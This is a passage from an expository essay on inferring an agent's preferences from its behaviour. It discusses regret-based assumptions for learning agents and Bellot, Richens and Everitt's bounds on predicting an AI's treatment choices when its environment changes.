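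In the moth's case, the economising would have happened during evolution. A simple reflex needs few neurons, but to explain the moth's behaviour this way, we need to know where its ancestors lived and how larger brains would have disadvantaged them.

The remaining normative assumption is that an agent's mistakes are worth making, given its limited resources. This seems wrong for the rats that gave themselves cocaine until they died. We could say that stopping would have demanded too much of them, but then any compulsion would count as a good use of limited resources.

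### An agent that learns

A weaker assumption is that an agent can make mistakes as long as it gradually stops making them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what this assumption guarantees. The agent sees the reward after each action, but the observer sees only the actions. The agent's total regret after T rounds is assumed to be at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T.

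For a learner facing the same choice every round, the observer can simply assume that the last action had a reward of 1 and everything else 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a helper that acts on this guess has a total regret of at most

1 + f(T)

In the proof, the helper copies the learner one round late, so it loses at most f(T) + 1 over T rounds. If f(T) is √T, the helper loses at most 101 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round. For a problem with several states, the bound is f(T) plus the number of states.

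This guarantee applies to a degenerate reward, which rewards whatever the agent does. It works because the learner eventually does nearly the right thing, so copying it is safe. But the helper can't work out what to do in a new environment by copying, as the paper acknowledges.

The assumption also doesn't rule out the zero reward. If Daniel takes cake every day, his regret is zero whether he wants only cake or likes all food equally. Of the three degenerate explanations, the assumption rules out only the reversed one.

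The observer can learn more if the learner approaches a Boltzmann policy with a known β. The observer can then estimate the log-policy reward from how often the learner takes each action, and early mistakes matter less as the counts grow. If the errors in the learner's own estimates add up to no more than about √T over T rounds, the observer's add up to about √(T log T), so the average error per round approaches zero. However, the bound divides by the probability of the rarest action. If the learner takes an action only once in 1,000 rounds, the limit on the observer's error can be hundreds of times looser than for common actions.

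The learning assumption suits an animal that has practised a task and gets feedback soon after each action, but not a moth, which never learns to avoid lamps. A language model learns during training, but its weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so it can make the same mistake in every new conversation. The assumption is also about the long run. An agent's average regret can approach zero even if it makes the same mistake for the first million rounds, so an observer needs to know how quickly it learns.

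The normative assumption here is that whatever an agent settles into doing is best for it, which rules out calling a lasting bad habit a mistake.

### Bounds in place of an answer

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider every model of the world that an agent might have, given its past behaviour, instead of looking for a single explanation. They then ask which of the agent's actions they can rule out in a new environment.

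They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent trained. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including the utility.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Now every patient will take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

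We know how the treatments work for the 40 per cent who already had that blood pressure, but not how well the AI expects them to work for the others once the drug has changed theirs. It may expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from none to all of the others, so the overall success rate it expects lies between 40 and 100 per cent. For treatment 0, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. The AI could therefore expect treatment 1 to do anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0, and we can't rule out either choice.

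If 90 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, the ranges would be 90 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 45 to 55 per cent for treatment 0. We could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the ranges. But they also prove that if the AI knows only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, we cannot rule out any decision from its behaviour in training.

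Behaviour doesn't reveal all of the agent's beliefs, even when the environment stays the same. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that we can never tell from an AI's behaviour whether it thinks a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group, because a perfectly fair belief is compatible with anything the AI does.

They then relax their assumptions. If the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the training environment, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI is only roughly rational, it may still choose the worse treatment when the difference is small, so ruling out a decision requires a larger difference.

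The most important change for inferring preferences is to allow that the AI may not want what the observer measures. If the AI has its own idea of health, which matches the measured one in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measurement shows a healthy patient, the worst case is −0.64. If nothing connects the two, the worst case is −1 for both treatments, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour does not help predict its choice.

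With no such link, the AI might want nothing, want whatever it happened to do, or want the opposite of health. Bellot and colleagues exclude these possibilities by assuming, rather than inferring from its behaviour, that the AI wants roughly what the observer measured. This is their normative assumption. There is at least some reason to expect it to hold for an AI system that developers trained on a known reward, but an observer of an animal or an unfamiliar mind would first have to find out what to measure.
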